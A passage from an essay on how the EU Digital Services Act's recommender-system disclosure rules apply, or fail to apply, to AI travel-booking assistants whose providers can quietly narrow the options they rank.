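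The Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that Article 27 applies beyond the very large platforms, though it exempts small companies. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling the user. Article 27 requires other platforms to describe any options that exist, but not to create one.

Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* identifies two further limits. The duty to explain parameters in the terms and conditions doesn't apply to search engines, and platforms don't have to list every parameter. An earlier EU regulation on rankings overlaps somewhat with the DSA, but according to Pinsent Masons, lawmakers created its ranking rules purely to protect business users, such as an airline that appears too far down a list, and not the travellers who read the list.

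It is doubtful whether Article 27 covers an agent like the Lisbon assistant. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. A travel marketplace that adds an assistant may fit this definition, but a private assistant that searches other companies' websites and books a ticket may not, even though it influences the outcome more than a ranked list does.

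Where Article 27 does apply, it requires platforms to disclose how a system chooses, but this may not reveal what the company wants from the choice. If commission were one of the main criteria for ranking flights, the platform would have to say so. But a company can also influence the result by deciding which options the system ranks. A disclosure for the robot could truthfully list the number of actions and the width of the gap as its main parameters and leave out the boxes, because the robot didn't choose where to put them. Similarly, "lowest total price" could accurately describe how an assistant ranks flights even after its provider has removed an airline.

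The information is also less useful in the terms and conditions, because a traveller deciding whether to approve a payment is unlikely to open them first. A line beside the fare, such as "We search only airlines that pay us commission," would tell them more. Caglar and colleagues' participants were more likely to follow the designer's route after reading a statement of that kind, so the line should come with a way to act on it, such as a button that repeats the search with every airline included. The button would need testing, since audits of YouTube's feedback controls have shown that such options can do little for ordinary users.
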